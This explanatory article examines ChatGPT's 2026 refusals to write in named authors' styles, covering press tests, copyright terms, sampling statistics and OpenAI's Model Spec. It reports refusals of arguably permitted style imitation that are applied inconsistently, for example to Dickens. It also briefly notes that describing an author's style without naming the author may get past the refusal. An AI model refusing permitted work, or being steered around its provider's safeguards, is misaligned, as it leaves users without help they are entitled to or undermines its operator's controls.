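# ChatGPT's refusal to imitate living authors' writing styles

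## What ChatGPT declines to do, and how a chatbot's behaviour is set

ChatGPT is a chatbot from the American company OpenAI that writes text in response to users' requests. Since its launch in 2022, users have asked it for stories, poems and letters in the style of famous writers, and for most of that time it complied. In July 2026, testers found that it had begun to decline requests for the style of a named living author. By the end of the month, it was declining for many dead authors too. Instead, it offered an original text with some of the author's broad qualities. OpenAI was then defending lawsuits from authors and publishers over its use of their books, and most press coverage connected the lawsuits with the refusals.

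A request for a scene in the style of Stephen King, the American horror novelist, became the usual example. When reporters at the technology site Ars Technica tried it, ChatGPT replied that it could not write in King's "exact style or closely imitate his distinctive voice" (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*). It then offered a piece with "the hallmarks of atmospheric, character-driven horror and small-town dread" (The Next Web, 2026, *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author*). Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, describes ChatGPT briefly refusing a request for John Steinbeck's style and then, unprompted, writing a 750-word story about the Depression.

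OpenAI did not publicly announce the change. Its public log of changes to the models behind ChatGPT, *Model Release Notes*, has no entry on authors' styles between May 2025 and August 2026, although it records changes as small as a cut in teasing phrases at the end of answers. But the log also omits a model update that the company announced on 6 August 2026 in *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大*, so the lack of an entry on style is weak evidence. According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not respond to Ars Technica, while SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers* reports that a representative declined to explain. Either way, the company gave no reason. From here on, "policy" therefore means a pattern that testers saw in ChatGPT's answers on particular days.

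### Copying, style and mood

People use "writing like King" to mean three different things, which are easier to tell apart with an invented novelist. Suppose a novelist named Joan Pettifer wrote a best-known book that opens with "The bus was late. The bus was late most days, and Colin, who had nowhere to be, took it personally."

A chatbot copies Pettifer if it prints those sentences again, or prints them with Colin renamed Martin.

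ChatGPT imitates Pettifer's style if it writes, "The soup was cold. The soup was cold every Tuesday, and Mrs Ames, who never ate soup, wrote to the council." The passage shares only the most common words with the original, but it has all of Pettifer's habits: the flat opening statement, the repetition that widens it, and the clause in the middle that makes the complaint absurd. Style in this sense is the set of recurring features in an author's prose, including word choice, rhythm, syntax, tone and habits of narration. A new text that openly imitates an author's style is a pastiche.

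ChatGPT borrows a genre or mood if it writes, "By four the rain had emptied the high street, and the man in the launderette had started folding other people's towels." This is small-town comedy about people with too little to do, which Pettifer and many other authors write.

US copyright law protects the sentences about Colin but generally leaves style and mood free. Judging by their wording, ChatGPT's refusals concern style, and the substitutes it offers are supposed to keep to genre and mood. In practice the distinction is unclear. When Keverenge asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* in King's style, ChatGPT refused to clone him but supplied a text that it described as capturing "the hallmarks of his style". The hallmarks it listed included creeping dread, which any horror writer may use, and conversational narration, which is a habit of prose, so by its own description ChatGPT supplied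 part of the imitation it had declined.

A Polish test, described in Spider's Web's *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (2026), left the opposite impression. The reporter asked for writing in the styles of the fantasy novelist Andrzej Sapkowski and the poet Czesław Miłosz, was offered prose and verse "in a kindred spirit", and found the results far from either man's writing. Both reporters may be right about what they saw, because "exact" and "closely" are matters of degree and ChatGPT's answers do not specify the degree.

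It is also unclear what triggers the refusal. Hajdari notes that a prompt describing an author's style without giving the name might still get through. If so, ChatGPT is refusing requests that name the author. A policy against producing text that sounds like King would also have to block descriptions of his style, since a good enough description should lead to much the same prose.

### Three ways to change the answers

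ChatGPT runs on language models, which are programs that compose text piece by piece. Each model uses billions of internal numbers, which its makers adjusted during training until its output resembled the texts and answers they wanted. OpenAI can make changes in three places that affect what users see, and it doesn't have to disclose any of these changes.

OpenAI can train the model further. It gives the model many sample requests with the answers it prefers, or scores the model's attempts and reinforces the good ones, and this changes the model's internal numbers. In October 2025, OpenAI used this kind of training to make GPT-5 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, recognise signs of mental distress more accurately. A habit learned in training stays with the model, so it should appear in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, as well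 as in ChatGPT. It should also extend to requests in other languages and to authors whom nobody at OpenAI considered. The model should be inconsistent in borderline cases, because it generalises from examples and doesn't work from a written list.

A quicker method is to change the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before each conversation and that users do not normally see. In January 2026 OpenAI updated the system prompt to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. One added sentence could similarly tell the model to decline close imitations of named authors. Refusals caused by such an instruction could start or stop overnight, for several models at once. They might repeat the instruction's wording, and they should not occur in the API, where developers supply their own instructions.

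The remaining method leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate filter that checks the request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does. ChatGPT appears to have used a crude filter of this kind. In December 2024 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that certain personal names stopped the ChatGPT apps but did not affect the API. Many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. A block on names is fairly easy to recognise because it cuts off the conversation every time, even when the mention is harmless.

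The refusals of July 2026 look different. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* describes a test in which the chatbot explained that Agatha Christie's works were still under copyright, then provided a text with qualities for which she is known. Engadget judged this closer to a disclaimer than to an outright refusal. This is evidence against a simple list of forbidden names, but it does not rule out every filter, because a filter can redirect a request instead of stopping it. OpenAI's note of October 2025 mentions a router, software that sends sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model.

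The helpful manner of the refusals is not evidence that they come from training either. In September 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, and changed the recommended refusal style to "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near a boundary more helpful and transparent. A chatbot that follows this advice will decline the imitation and offer something close to it, whatever the cause of the refusal. The remark about copyright is also weak evidence, because the model generates it like any other text and can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour without having access to the real one.

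Uneven results do not show how the behaviour was set either. SAYS, a Malaysian site, reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate the novelist Ahadiat Akashah but still appeared to imitate three other living Malaysian writers, Ramlee Awang Murshid, A Samad Said and Hilal Asyraf. Training could leave such gaps, and so could an instruction that left the model to determine whose books are in copyright. An incomplete list of names could also explain them, though it would be odd for a list to include Akashah but omit Samad Said, one of Malaysia's national laureates.

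Hajdari's statement that OpenAI "quietly reprogrammed" the chatbot is consistent with all these methods, but the article offers no evidence for any of them. The speed of the change perhaps suggests a new instruction, since the refusals seem to have spread from living to dead authors within two weeks. But OpenAI updates its models often, so this is weak evidence. A better test would be to send identical prompts to the same model through ChatGPT and through the API, with no standing instructions in the API version. The press reports describe only answers given in ChatGPT. Public evidence does not show which method OpenAI used, or whether it combined several.

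### Why one prompt proves little

A language model usually has several possible continuations at each step and picks among them partly at random, so the same prompt can bring a refusal one time and a pastiche the next. If ChatGPT refuses a certain request 70 per cent of the time, someone who tries it once will probably report a refusal and may conclude that the request is off limits. Four tries would all end in refusal only about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Even ten refusals in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a chatbot that complies one time in four.

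OpenAI has allowed for this in its own testing. When it released its o3-pro model in June 2025, it published results from an evaluation that gave the model credit for a question only if it answered correctly in all four attempts. Engadget and Keverenge mention no repeated runs. Their tests show that ChatGPT could refuse in late July, but not how often it did.

The name "ChatGPT" also covers more than one model at any time. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI began giving a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to paying subscribers, but not to users on the free plan, on the cheaper Go plan or without an account. A few days earlier, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a page that tracks OpenAI's release notes, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini had become the fallback for anyone who used up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant. The fallback does not appear in the model menu, so a tester running a long series of prompts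 could have switched models partway through without choosing to.

The research outlet No Latency published results on 15 July in which ChatGPT still imitated dead authors, but by 27 July Ars Technica had found that it refused. The Next Web interprets this as a policy change between the two dates. Some of the difference could also be due to the testers using different models that were available at the same time, if one had a paid account and the other a free one, or if the new model reached one of them first. Engadget and Spider's Web got refusals for dead authors in the same few days as Ars Technica, which makes a real change the more likely explanation but doesn't show exactly when it happened.

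Models also change while keeping the same name. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and moved free users to another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In October it began replacing both in ordinary chats, with GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for the rest, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The July tests predate these changes, so new tests are needed to find out how ChatGPT now answers such requests.

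ChatGPT may behave differently for two users on the same plan. Users can choose its tone in the settings, new features reach some people before others, and some models draw on memories of earlier conversations. The same prompt may therefore produce different responses for a novelist who has spent months drafting horror with ChatGPT and a reporter who has just opened an account.

Testers usually word their requests differently. One asks for a new opening scene, another for a rewriting of Homer, a third for a mystery about a missing husband, and only some ask for an author's "exact" style. The most informative comparisons hold the task fixed and vary one thing. Keverenge's test came close to this. ChatGPT would not imitate King when rewriting the *Odyssey*, but it did imitate Christopher Marlowe or William Shakespeare, which shows that it was not refusing all style requests.

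### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Even perfect tests would show only what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's own documents are the place to look for what the company wants it to do, though they may be out of date or omit a rule. Statutes and court filings show what an author could sue over and which claims OpenAI has had to defend against. They can make a legal motive for the refusals plausible, but they cannot show that OpenAI acted on it.

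Whether the refusals withhold anything of value depends on how good the imitations are. Experiments can test whether readers mistake an imitation for the author's work, or prefer it. Stylometry, the statistical measurement of style, can detect regularities that no reader would notice, so a text might fool most readers and still fail a stylometric test. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had GPT-4o and two rival models imitate Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and used software classifiers to help judge how well the results matched. Those models are several generations older than the ones that began refusing in July 2026, so the study's results may not apply to the newer models.

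Writers and users can report how the change affected their work and whether they wanted it. A Reddit complaint about a ruined prompt is good evidence that one person relied on the feature, but it doesn't show how many others did.

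## Tests of ChatGPT and four other chatbots in July and August 2026

On 15 July 2026 the research outlet No Latency published an audit of how chatbots respond to requests to write in the style of a named author. The audit covered 35 responses from five chatbots: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity. According to The Next Web, ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently.

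ChatGPT was therefore already refusing to imitate living authors before the burst of news reports at the end of July. Some of those reports made the order of events unclear. Keverenge, writing on 28 July, presents the block on living authors as new while citing the audit that had already found it. Hajdari places the audit "a few months ago", which makes the block's later extension to dead authors look slower than it was.

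It is unclear when the refusals to imitate living authors began. No Latency must have run its prompts some time before it published the results, but that could have been before or after 9 July, when OpenAI began to release GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a similar test from the spring, the audit shows only the latest date the refusals could have begun.

It is also unclear which authors No Latency tried. Keverenge reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate King and the American novelist Amy Tan but produced pastiches of Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. All four are among the five authors Ars Technica tried later in the month, so Keverenge may have mixed up the two tests. The Next Web names none of the authors No Latency tried, and its remark about recent deaths fits neither Dickens, who died in 1870, nor Hemingway, who died in 1961.

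If ChatGPT imitated Dickens for No Latency in early July and refused to on 27 July, the two tests are a before-and-after comparison on the same author, which helps date the change. But if Keverenge did mix up the names, the tests used different authors, and that could explain some of the difference in results.

### How much 35 responses can show

If No Latency divided its prompts evenly, each chatbot gave seven responses. A chatbot that complied all seven times could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 35 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because a chatbot that refuses 35 per cent of such requests has about a 5 per cent chance of complying seven times in a row (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Likewise, a chatbot that refused all seven times could still comply with up to about 35 per cent of requests.

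ChatGPT's result is weaker still, because its seven prompts were divided between living and dead authors. If, for example, four named living authors and three named dead ones, four refusals out of four are compatible with a compliance rate of up to 53 per cent for living authors, and three compliances out of three with a refusal rate of up to 63 per cent for dead ones. "Refused the living, complied for the dead" may thus describe a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule.

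Chance is an unlikely explanation, though. If ChatGPT's refusals had not depended on whether an author was alive, the four refusals could have fallen on any four of the seven names. Only one of the 35 possible sets of four matches the living authors exactly. On these assumed numbers, the audit is decent evidence that ChatGPT treated living and dead authors differently, but it is poor evidence of how often ChatGPT refused either group.

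The evidence for a difference between Gemini and Perplexity is much stronger. According to Keverenge's summary, Gemini complied with named-author requests without restriction, while Perplexity refused to copy living or dead authors. This may mean that Gemini complied with all seven requests and Perplexity refused all seven. If so, the chance that all seven compliances would come from Gemini is 1 in 3,432, assuming the two chatbots were equally likely to comply.

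These calculations assume that the responses are independent, which they may not be. If a tester sends all seven prompts in one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its input, and a model that has just refused to imitate King is more likely to refuse to imitate Tan. Seven responses from one conversation would then provide little more evidence than one. The Next Web and Keverenge do not report whether No Latency started a new conversation for each prompt or ran any prompt twice.

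### How the other four chatbots responded

The Next Web reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity refused requests to imitate living authors and offered an alternative. Claude and Copilot complied but added caveats about originality, while Gemini complied without visible caveats. According to Keverenge, only Perplexity also refused to imitate dead authors, which made it the strictest of the five at that point. By the end of the month, ChatGPT had mostly adopted the same position.

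A response that opens with a refusal can contain the same imitation as one that only adds a caveat. Suppose Claude writes the passage about the cold soup with all the habits of the invented novelist Joan Pettifer, and adds a note that it is an original pastiche. Suppose ChatGPT declines to copy Pettifer's exact style, then supplies the same passage as a text with "the hallmarks" of her work. A tester who judges by the opening sentence will record one compliance and one refusal, even though the prose is identical.

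A tester would have to score the refusal and the text separately to avoid this problem. Neither The Next Web nor Keverenge mentions a measurement of how closely the chatbots' texts resembled the named authors' writing. The audit's ranking therefore describes what the chatbots said about the request, and it may not match a ranking of how much each one imitated the authors.

ChatGPT's own record shows that its refusal is a matter of policy rather than capability. It had imitated living authors for years and, in the audit, still imitated dead ones. A lack of skill can't explain that pattern, because reproducing a writer's sentence rhythms takes the same skill whether or not the writer is alive. The Next Web reaches the same conclusion but considers the disagreement among the companies "the strongest sign this is policy rather than capability". That disagreement is weaker evidence, because Gemini's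 compliance shows only that Gemini can imitate an author, not that ChatGPT can.

Copilot's behaviour is a possible clue to how OpenAI set up ChatGPT's refusals. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, although it has since developed some of its own. If an OpenAI model answered the audit's prompts in Copilot, then closely related models imitated living authors in one product and declined in the other. That would fit an instruction or filter that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT better than refusals learned in training. But Copilot may have been using one of Microsoft's own models, or an older OpenAI model from before any such training. A test that recorded the model behind each answer could help distinguish between these explanations.

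Perplexity has let subscribers choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If it refuses whichever model the subscriber selects, the refusals probably come from Perplexity's own instructions, but if they stop when the subscriber switches to a Google model, they come from another company's model. The accounts of the audit do not report which model the testers selected.

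A company's legal exposure alone does not predict how strict its chatbot is. Gemini complied outright even though Google faced a copyright suit from publishers, and Claude complied with caveats even though Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

### Late July: the refusals reach dead authors

On 27 July Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT now also refused to imitate dead authors. The Next Web lists Dickens, Hemingway and J.K. Rowling among the authors tested, and the full list in Spider's Web adds King and Tan. ChatGPT declined to imitate any of the five directly and offered a substitute each time.

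Five refusals out of five would be fairly good evidence of a general pattern, but only the refusals for Dickens and Hemingway are evidence that it extends to dead authors. A chatbot that still imitated dead authors half the time would refuse both a quarter of the time. If nobody else had tried, it would have been reasonable to attribute the result to luck.

Other outlets tested dead authors, and within three days the number ChatGPT had refused to imitate rose from two to five. Engadget asked for Agatha Christie's style and got the reply about copyright. Spider's Web asked for Czesław Miłosz, who died in 2004, and for the living Andrzej Sapkowski. Fast Company, whose test Hajdari describes, asked for John Steinbeck. Keverenge found the only two dead authors ChatGPT would imitate, William Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe.

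The audit is again assumed to have included three dead authors, all of whom ChatGPT imitated. In late July, it imitated two of seven dead authors and refused the other five, so it complied with five of the ten requests overall. If ChatGPT had not changed and the compliances were scattered at random, there would be roughly a one in twelve chance that all three of the audit's requests were among them. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that ChatGPT changed.

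The evidence looks stronger if we leave out Shakespeare and Marlowe, since a chatbot might treat Elizabethan dramatists differently from modern writers. That leaves eight requests and three compliances, and all three compliances would fall in the audit by chance once in 56 cases. But dropping inconvenient data after seeing the results is bad practice, so the true figure is probably between the two.

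The late-July tests also have a selection problem. Reporters tried ChatGPT because they had read that it was refusing, and a reporter who got a good Hemingway pastiche had less of a story to publish. Nobody knows how many successful attempts went unreported. Engadget mentions that users had posted similar complaints on social media, which is some evidence that the refusals were not rare, but users also tend to post about refusals rather than successful pastiches.

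The press repeats the same few tests, which makes the evidence look larger than it is. Hajdari's article covers three tests, but most of the other coverage had already included two of them, by Ars Technica and Engadget. *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT* (2026), an essay in the Spanish magazine Jot Down, names King, Rowling, Dickens and Hemingway, all from Ars Technica's list, and concludes that the restriction has spread to all writers, living or dead. Keverenge's results with Shakespeare and Marlowe had contradicted that conclusion weeks before the essay came out.

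ChatGPT offered to write a substitute for King, and it wrote substitutes for Christie and Steinbeck without first offering. Its description of the Steinbeck story listed "stark naturalism, economic hardship, vivid rural landscapes, social inequality". Naturalism is a literary movement, and the other three are settings or subjects that any writer can use. None describes how Steinbeck builds a sentence. The list for King included conversational narration, so ChatGPT seems to have come closer to King's style than to Steinbeck's, though it refused to imitate either.

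Hajdari adds that, in early tests, the substitutes often read flatter than the originals and came in short paragraphs. Chatbots commonly write in short paragraphs whatever the request, so the model may have fallen back on its usual style. Hajdari is reporting an impression, however, and does not identify the tests behind it.

### Fifteen authors and three possible rules

The late-July outlets and the Malaysian site SAYS asked ChatGPT to imitate the styles of a total of fifteen authors. The table leaves out No Latency's audit because the audit's list of names is uncertain and ChatGPT seems to have changed afterward.

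The two copyright columns follow different rules. In the United States, copyright in a book published before 1978 generally lasts 95 years from publication, so books from 1930 and earlier were in the public domain by 2026. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, copyright generally lasts until the end of the 70th year after the author's death. An author's early books can be out of copyright in the United States while all of their books remain in copyright in Europe.

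| Author | Living or dead | US copyright in 2026 | EU and UK copyright | ChatGPT's response | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | Living | In copyright | In copyright | Refused | Ars Technica, Keverenge |
| J.K. Rowling | Living | In copyright | In copyright | Refused | Ars Technica |
| Amy Tan | Living | In copyright | In copyright | Refused | Ars Technica |
| Andrzej Sapkowski | Living | In copyright | In copyright | Refused | Spider's Web |
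| Ahadiat Akashah | Living | In copyright | In copyright | Refused | SAYS |
| Ramlee Awang Murshid | Living | In copyright | In copyright | Complied | SAYS |
| A Samad Said | Living | In copyright | In copyright | Complied | SAYS |
| Hilal Asyraf | Living | In copyright | In copyright | Complied | SAYS |
| Czesław Miłosz | Died 2004 | In copyright | Until end of 2074 | Refused | Spider's Web |
| Agatha Christie | Died 1976 | Free up to 1930, later books in copyright | Until end of 2046 | Refused | Engadget |
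| John Steinbeck | Died 1968 | Free up to 1930, later books in copyright | Until end of 2038 | Refused | Fast Company |
| Ernest Hemingway | Died 1961 | Free up to 1930, later books in copyright | Until end of 2031 | Refused | Ars Technica |
| Charles Dickens | Died 1870 | Public domain | Public domain | Refused | Ars Technica |
| William Shakespeare | Died 1616 | Public domain | Public domain | Complied | Keverenge |
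| Christopher Marlowe | Died 1593 | Public domain | Public domain | Complied | Keverenge |

The simplest rule, refusing to imitate only living authors, fits the audit's results but not ChatGPT's refusals by late July. ChatGPT refused Engadget's request to imitate Agatha Christie, who had been dead for fifty years, and it also refused to imitate Miłosz, Steinbeck, Hemingway and Dickens. OpenAI already had a living-only rule for artists in its image model DALL·E 3.

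The Next Web proposes that OpenAI had extended the refusals to "anyone still in copyright". This explains why ChatGPT refused to imitate Christie and is consistent with the reason it gave. It also explains the refusals to imitate Miłosz, Steinbeck and Hemingway, if an author counts as in copyright when any of their books is. But it doesn't explain the refusal to imitate Dickens, whose books are out of copyright everywhere and whom The Next Web lists among the refused authors a few paragraphs earlier.

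Hajdari and the essay in Jot Down describe a broader rule, under which ChatGPT refuses to imitate any named author. That rule would explain why it refused to imitate Dickens, but not why it rewrote the *Odyssey* in the styles of Shakespeare and Marlowe without objection.

As a rough comparison, the copyright rule correctly predicts the result for eleven of the fifteen authors, the rule against every named author for ten, and the rule against living authors for seven. The small gap between the first two is weak evidence, since the outlets mostly chose modern authors, for whom both rules predict a refusal. Their predictions differ only for Dickens, Shakespeare and Marlowe, and no outlet reports trying any of the three more than once. Their ranking might have reversed if Keverenge had picked Jane Austen and George Eliot instead of Shakespeare and Marlowe.

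The three compliant responses for living Malaysian writers count against all three rules equally. Without SAYS's four authors, the copyright rule would fail only for Dickens.

### What could explain Dickens and the Malaysian writers

ChatGPT's refusal to imitate Dickens may be a mistake. If ChatGPT followed a copyright rule but wrongly refused one public-domain author in five, it would refuse exactly one of three such requests about 38 per cent of the time (3 × 0.2 × 0.8² ≈ 0.38). Its refusal for Dickens and compliance for Shakespeare and Marlowe therefore fit a copyright rule with a moderate error rate.

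A language model could easily make this kind of mistake. If it learned from examples to refuse requests for King, Rowling and Christie, it could extend the refusal to Dickens, who was also a famous novelist writing in English, though much earlier. Shakespeare and Marlowe wrote plays, mostly in verse, and people often use "Shakespearean" for a whole period's way of talking. The model may therefore treat a request for Shakespeare as a request for Elizabethan English rather than for one author's style. It would probably treat Homer and Chaucer the same way, but Austen is harder to predict because she was a novelist like Dickens.

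The tasks also differed. Ars Technica asked for a new story, whereas Keverenge asked for a new version of the *Odyssey*, a poem nearly three thousand years old. Perhaps ChatGPT is less likely to refuse to rewrite an old text because the request looks like a school exercise. It refused to rewrite the same poem in King's style, so the task can't be the whole explanation, but it might still affect the result when the author is a borderline case. Asking for the *Odyssey* in Dickens's style would have settled this.

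Wording may have a similar effect. A chatbot may respond differently to a request for the exact style of Dickens than to a request for a story "a bit like Dickens", but none of the outlets reports trying both.

Copyright applies to individual books rather than to authors. Christie's first ten crime novels and thrillers, from *The Mysterious Affair at Styles* (1920) to *The Murder at the Vicarage* (1930), are in the public domain in the United States, including the first novels to feature Hercule Poirot and Miss Marple. ChatGPT's remark to Engadget that her works "are still under copyright" is therefore true in Europe but only partly true in the United States, where Engadget is based. The same goes for Hemingway, whose *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms* are also in the American public domain.

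A rule about copyright would therefore have to specify how many of an author's books must be out of copyright, and in which country, before ChatGPT will imitate the author. If OpenAI left these details to the model, the answers would depend on the model's recall of publication dates, and errors like the one about Christie would be common. If the company wanted to be safe everywhere, it would use whichever country's term was longer. ChatGPT still wouldn't refuse to imitate Dickens unless it had his dates badly wrong.

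George Orwell would make a good test of whether ChatGPT's refusals depend on the user's country. He died in 1950, so his books have been out of copyright in the European Union and the United Kingdom since 2021. In the United States, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* remains in copyright until the end of 2044. If ChatGPT imitates Orwell for a user in Dublin but refuses a user in Boston, it is applying local copyright law. Refusing both users would suggest that it follows American law or a blanket rule, and imitating him for both would suggest that it uses the author's date of death.

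The Malaysian results are harder to explain as random error. ChatGPT complied for three of the table's twelve authors with books still in copyright, and all three are among SAYS's four. If the compliances had fallen at random among the twelve, this would have happened about one time in 55. So something about either the writers or the test was probably different.

The difference may be fame. A model's training data contains far more about Rowling than about Hilal Asyraf, including many discussions of her books and her rights. The model may not associate the less familiar name with the kind of author it has learned to refuse to imitate. The most famous writers would then get the most protection, which would be odd for a policy meant to protect writers. But fame wouldn't explain why ChatGPT refused to imitate Ahadiat Akashah, and A Samad Said is well known in Malaysia.

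ChatGPT may also have agreed to imitate the three Malaysian writers without being able to do so. A model with little information about an author's prose may label generic text as being in that author's style. SAYS reports that ChatGPT "appeared" to imitate the writers, which is consistent with this possibility. This would be the reverse of its behaviour with King, whose style it declined to imitate but then partly imitated.

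ChatGPT may also not be following a rule with a clear boundary. OpenAI could have told the model something as loose as "avoid closely imitating identifiable authors whose work may be protected" and left the rest to the model's judgement. Refusals would then become gradually less common from King to Christie to Dickens to Shakespeare. A firm copyright rule with random errors would instead produce a high refusal rate for every author in copyright and a low one for everyone else. One answer per author is not enough to distinguish these two patterns.

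Repeated requests could distinguish between these explanations. A tester could ask for one short scene in the styles of King, Christie, Orwell, Dickens and Shakespeare, twenty times each, with every request in a new conversation. If ChatGPT complied all twenty times for Dickens, the true refusal rate would be below about 14 per cent, and the refusal that Ars Technica got would look like chance or an effect of the wording. If it refused Dickens half the time, that would be strong evidence against the copyright rule. The test would take a hundred prompts, which one person could send in an afternoon if usage limits allowed.

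### August and the later models

The latest test with a known date is the Steinbeck test, which Hajdari reported on 30 July. The Jot Down essay came out on 24 August and repeats the July findings. According to the page's metadata, the magazine last edited it on 6 August, the day of OpenAI's model update, so the essay is not evidence that the refusals continued after that update.

OpenAI has since replaced the models the outlets tested. By 4 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, which *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* (Hale, 2026) described as a major upgrade for businesses. No published test shows whether GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses the same named-author requests.

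The outcome may depend on how OpenAI produced the refusals. An instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt is easy to copy from one model to the next, but a newer model may interpret it differently, and a more capable one might correctly judge Dickens's copyright status when its predecessor did not. If the refusals came from training, OpenAI would have had to repeat that training for each new model, and the requests ChatGPT refuses could change slightly each time.

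Other models are also worth testing, and some may matter more than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, lists three cheaper models beside it: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI recommends Terra for "clear, natural writing", among other uses, so a developer building a tool for novelists might well choose it. Most people who ask ChatGPT for a story in the style of Stephen King use free accounts, which have mostly run on GPT-6 Luna since October.

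## OpenAI's written rules on style, for text and for images

OpenAI has published a rule against imitating living artists in images, but its published documents contain no such rule for authors' prose. The closest is a general instruction in its Model Spec to respect creators' rights.

### Creators in the Model Spec

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included the rule "Respect creators and their rights." The rule, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required the model to respect "creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful to users.

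It is unclear whether the rule covers style. Copyright generally doesn't protect style, so a model that interpreted the rule as being about legal rights would write the Stephen King pastiche. But the rule also mentions creators and their work separately from their rights, and a model could interpret respect for creators as a reason not to imitate their style.

OpenAI kept the rule when it rewrote the Spec in February 2025. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz's summary of that version, lists it among the platform-level rules, which users could not override. OpenAI described the new section on limits as "comprehensive, fully covering all the reasons" for which its models should refuse a request. If that still holds, the Spec should contain the reason for refusing to imitate King, and the creators rule is the most likely one.

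However, OpenAI says in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025 that the public version "may not include every detail". The two statements are compatible if the Spec gives the general reason for a refusal and OpenAI does not publish some of the detailed applications. OpenAI could then interpret "respect creators" as "do not closely imitate a named author" in an internal policy and publish only the general rule.

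The October 2025 version also ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' requests, and guidelines, which a user can override by implication. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. A request for a story in King's style is also a user's request about manner, so the model should honour it unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it. ChatGPT's refusals are therefore consistent with the Spec only if OpenAI reads the creators rule broadly or has added a system-level instruction.

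OpenAI does not seem to have written a more specific rule since. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that the Spec then in force, from December 2025, had no rule for text equivalent to the rule on living artists. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), is consistent with this, since it presents the December update as about users aged 13 to 17.

OpenAI has updated its Model Spec twice since the refusals became news. On 18 August 2026, three weeks after the press reports, it changed its guidance on teenagers and on false premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October it reorganised the whole document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values. OpenAI does not mention authors' styles in its release notes on these updates.

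Release notes leave out small edits, so OpenAI could have added a short example about a named author without announcing it. An outside reader, Mowshowitz (2026), worked through a comparison of the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, concentrating on what seemed new and important, and judged the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". None of the review's sixteen headings concerns creators or copyright.

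According to the October notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the update "retires most detailed style guidance". "Style" here means the model's own manner of answering, so OpenAI did not retire a rule about authors. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI removed whole sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should now follow users' preferences more closely.

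### What users may do

OpenAI's separate *Usage policies* (2026) set out what people may do with its services. The current version took effect on 20 November. It forbids "attempts to infringe on intellectual property rights of others" and lists impersonation alongside fraud, scams and spam, but does not mention imitating a style. A horror story labelled "after Stephen King" would not normally break either rule, but selling it as King's own work would be impersonation.

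The policies also restrict uses of a person's likeness, including their "photorealistic image or voice", that could confuse people about what is authentic. "Voice" almost certainly means the sound of someone speaking here, rather than an author's literary voice, because it appears beside "photorealistic image".

These rules did not change around the time of the refusals. The changelog has no entry between 29 October 2025 and 21 October 2026, and a copy of the policies printed in November 2025 contains the same clause on intellectual property. A user who asked ChatGPT for a King pastiche in June 2026 and again in late July got different answers under the same policy.

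Read strictly, OpenAI's ban on "circumventing our safeguards" could cover someone who, after ChatGPT refuses a request, describes King's style without naming him. It would be strange for OpenAI to enforce the ban this way, since ChatGPT itself offers to work from an author's broad qualities.

Users can also paste in an author's pages instead of naming the author. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should assume that users have the rights to text they supply, and should translate, paraphrase or correct it even when it is sensitive. But this permission covers only reworking that text, and it lifts only the restrictions on sensitive material. It doesn't settle what ChatGPT should do for a novelist who gives her own name, pastes in three of her own chapters and asks for a fourth.

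### Living artists and Studio Ghibli

In 2023, three years before the text refusals, OpenAI released DALL·E 3, an image model it had designed to decline requests for the style of a living artist. In March 2025 it gave ChatGPT a new image generator, built into GPT-4o. This generator could imitate many artists because OpenAI had trained it on images in "a vast variety of image styles".

OpenAI set out the new image generator's rule in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). A system card describes a model's risks and safeguards. In the addendum, OpenAI acknowledges that the generator can produce images resembling some artists' work when a prompt contains the artist's name. This had raised concerns "within the creative community", so OpenAI took what it called a conservative approach and added a refusal for requests to generate "an image in the style of a living artist".

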